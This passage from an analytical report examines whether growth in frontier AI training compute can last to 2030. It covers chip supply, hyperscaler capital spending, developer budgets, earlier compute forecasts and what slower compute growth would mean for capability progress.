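The limit on run length also affects spending, because a run that lasts 1.4 times as long costs about 1.4 times as much. If developers did not put that money into extra chips instead, spending growth would fall from 3.5× to 2.5× a year and compute growth from 5× to about 3.6×.

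### Chip supply and the leading developers' share

The supply of new computing power has grown about 2.5× a year, half the growth rate of frontier training compute. This difference can last for some time because Grok 4's training run used only about a five-hundredth of what the world's AI chips could do in a year. If both rates continue, the largest training run would use a tenth of the world's yearly capacity around 2031.

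But a developer can train only on the chips it owns or rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were already running. OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

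Epoch AI illustrates how quickly developers could run out of room to grow faster than the world's total compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of that total and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. Developers can also take capacity from one another, as when Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, but this doesn't increase the total.

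After that, the leading developers' compute could grow no faster than the supply. To keep supply growing 4× a year with chips improving 1.49× a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's yearly output, and thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

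### Capital spending and revenue

Most of the money for AI data centers comes from a few large cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

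Their income is growing much more slowly. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI analysis of these four companies and Oracle, in which capital spending grew about 70% a year and cash from operations about 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta spent more than their operations brought in, according to Fitzgerald, and the four companies' free cash flow over the previous year was $62 billion, down 70%. They can no longer fund 70% growth from income alone, though they can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has already raised $85 billion in equity.

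Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off from 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion in 2026, then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If the share spent on AI chips stays the same and price-performance grows 1.49× a year, the computing power bought each year would rise 7.6-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 1.7× a year. It would rise 39-fold over the same period if it grew 2.5× a year.

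But these forecasts have a poor record. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

If capital spending stopped rising, growth in the total stock of computing power would also take several years to slow to the pace of chip improvement. Suppose the computing power bought each year had long grown 2.5× annually before spending went flat. Because of better chips, each year's purchases would still add 1.49 times as much computing power as the previous year's. If no chips were retired, the stock would grow 1.9× in the first year, 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third.

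The largest training run is still a small part of a developer's own budget. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The next table compares a $1 billion run whose cost grows 3.5× a year with a $50 billion budget that grows 70% a year, the recent growth rate of hyperscaler spending.

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Developer's compute budget | Run's share of budget |
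|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2% |
| 2027 | $3.5 billion | $85 billion | 4% |
| 2028 | $12 billion | $145 billion | 8% |
| 2029 | $43 billion | $246 billion | 17% |
| 2030 | $150 billion | $418 billion | 36% |
| 2031 | $525 billion | $710 billion | 74% |

Experiments and customers also need compute. At the top of Cottier and colleagues' range, the whole project takes four times as much compute as the final run. At that ratio, the project in this example would cost more than the entire budget by 2030.

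The $525 billion is an amortized cost. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, a year-long run at that price would need roughly $1.5 trillion of hardware, more than Vanguard's 2030 figure for all the hyperscalers combined.

Revenue could support faster growth than the table assumes. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would grow 4.6× in a year, enough to keep up with a 3.5× rise in training costs. Its growth rate has varied widely, however. Annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion.

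### How earlier forecasts turned out

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. It attributed this growth mainly to researchers using more chips and accepting the cost, and argued that the trend could last several more years. Soon afterward, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a congressional committee to expect it to continue for another five years.

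In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) replied that budgets could not keep up with the growth in training compute. Carey estimated that the largest experiment cost about $10 million and assumed that computation would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. If the compute trend continued, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could sustain the trend for five or six years before the cost reached $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend to ten years.

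The tenfold trend ended long before it exhausted anyone's budget. GPT-4 came out almost five years after OpenAI's article and cost about $40 million to train, 1/500 of Carey's limit for companies. It used about 130 times the compute that Carey listed for AlphaGo Zero, whereas tenfold yearly growth would have made it more than 60,000 times. Brockman's forecast was therefore wrong. Carey, whose conclusion held, had warned that the trend might stop before the money ran out.

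Growth may never have been that fast. Epoch AI's later list puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 1/250 of Carey's estimate. With Epoch's figure, the increase OpenAI found between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero falls from 300,000-fold to about 1,200-fold, or 3.3× a year over six years.

In 2022, Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with compute doubling every six months, and found that this slower trend could last another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on hardware progress. It put 75% weight on the shortest period and projected that compute growth would gradually return to the pace of Moore's law. Its median projection for the training compute of the largest model in 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26, but Grok 4 used more than three times that upper bound.

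Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, and priced it at Google's cloud rates. By October 2024, the largest training run would have cost a larger share of US GDP than the Apollo programme did in its peak year, and by June 2026 it would have cost more than the entire US GDP. Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027, because total compute would be doubling about seven times as often.

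Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied. Their budget arithmetic correctly showed that the trend could not continue, but it could not predict the growth rate that would follow. They expected progress to rely on better algorithms and hardware "rather than massive increases in compute usage", but compute kept growing 4–5× a year. They also cited experts who doubted that developers could spread the training of a transformer over many more chips than the 4,480 used for one of the largest models of the time. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,384 chips.

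Cottier and colleagues made a more modest forecast in 2024. With costs rising 2.4× a year, they expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. This looks on schedule, since Grok 4's run had cost about half that by July 2025 and ten more months of growth at that rate would double the cost. Developers have disclosed too little about their 2026 models to show whether any run has cost more than $1 billion, and most of that year's Claude models probably cost far less.

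### Whether fast growth can last until 2030

Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that the trends in training compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". In an earlier report on bottlenecks, it said that such scaling depended on whether developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Pilz and colleagues extend their own trends to project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, more than eight times the power of the New Carlisle data center in 2026.

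Construction already under way supports fast growth for about two more years. By November 2026, Colossus 2 had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, twice the record as of that May. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Training on all of Hyperion for nine months, at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, would use about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would require 9 × 10^28 by the end of that run. A developer could make up the difference by using 8-bit numbers and more than one site. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several clusters.

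Very large runs also face a technical limit, because chips spend more time exchanging data as more of them share a calculation. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology, a three-month run cannot use its hardware efficiently beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 40 times Grok 4's compute. The largest run would reach that size in late 2027 if training compute grows 5× a year, or in early 2030 if it grows 2.2× a year.

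Growth could also slow because larger projects take longer. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately, but a data center costing $10 billion or more takes two to three years to build, and a $300 billion investment would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors would also want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. On these assumptions, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than in 2030 as current trends suggest.

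The article expected a slowdown soon, but spending growth has not yet slowed. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2× a year at the time, and the company planned to triple it in 2026. Lead times can also shrink, as xAI showed by building the first phase of Colossus in 122 days.

Growth near 5× a year therefore looks possible until about 2028. To sustain it to 2030, developers would have to keep lengthening training runs past their economic limit or add chips even faster than they do now, just as their budgets and share of supply come under strain. Growth of 2× to 3.6× a year seems more likely by then, unless revenue keeps multiplying as it did in 2026.

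### Slower compute and slower progress

Capability growth would probably slow less than compute growth, because algorithms improve as well. If better algorithms are worth a threefold increase in compute each year, annual compute growth of 5× has the effect of 15× growth. With flat spending, the combined figure would be about 4.5×. On a log scale, flat spending would reduce the growth rate of compute by 75%, but the combined rate by only 45%.

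This calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate with less compute. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a shortage would probably slow that work too. A 2024 Epoch AI study also attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to larger scale.

More recent evidence suggests the link between compute and capability can change quickly. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose 6 points a year for ordinary language models. Its leading score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's trend for training compute stayed at 5× a year throughout. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.
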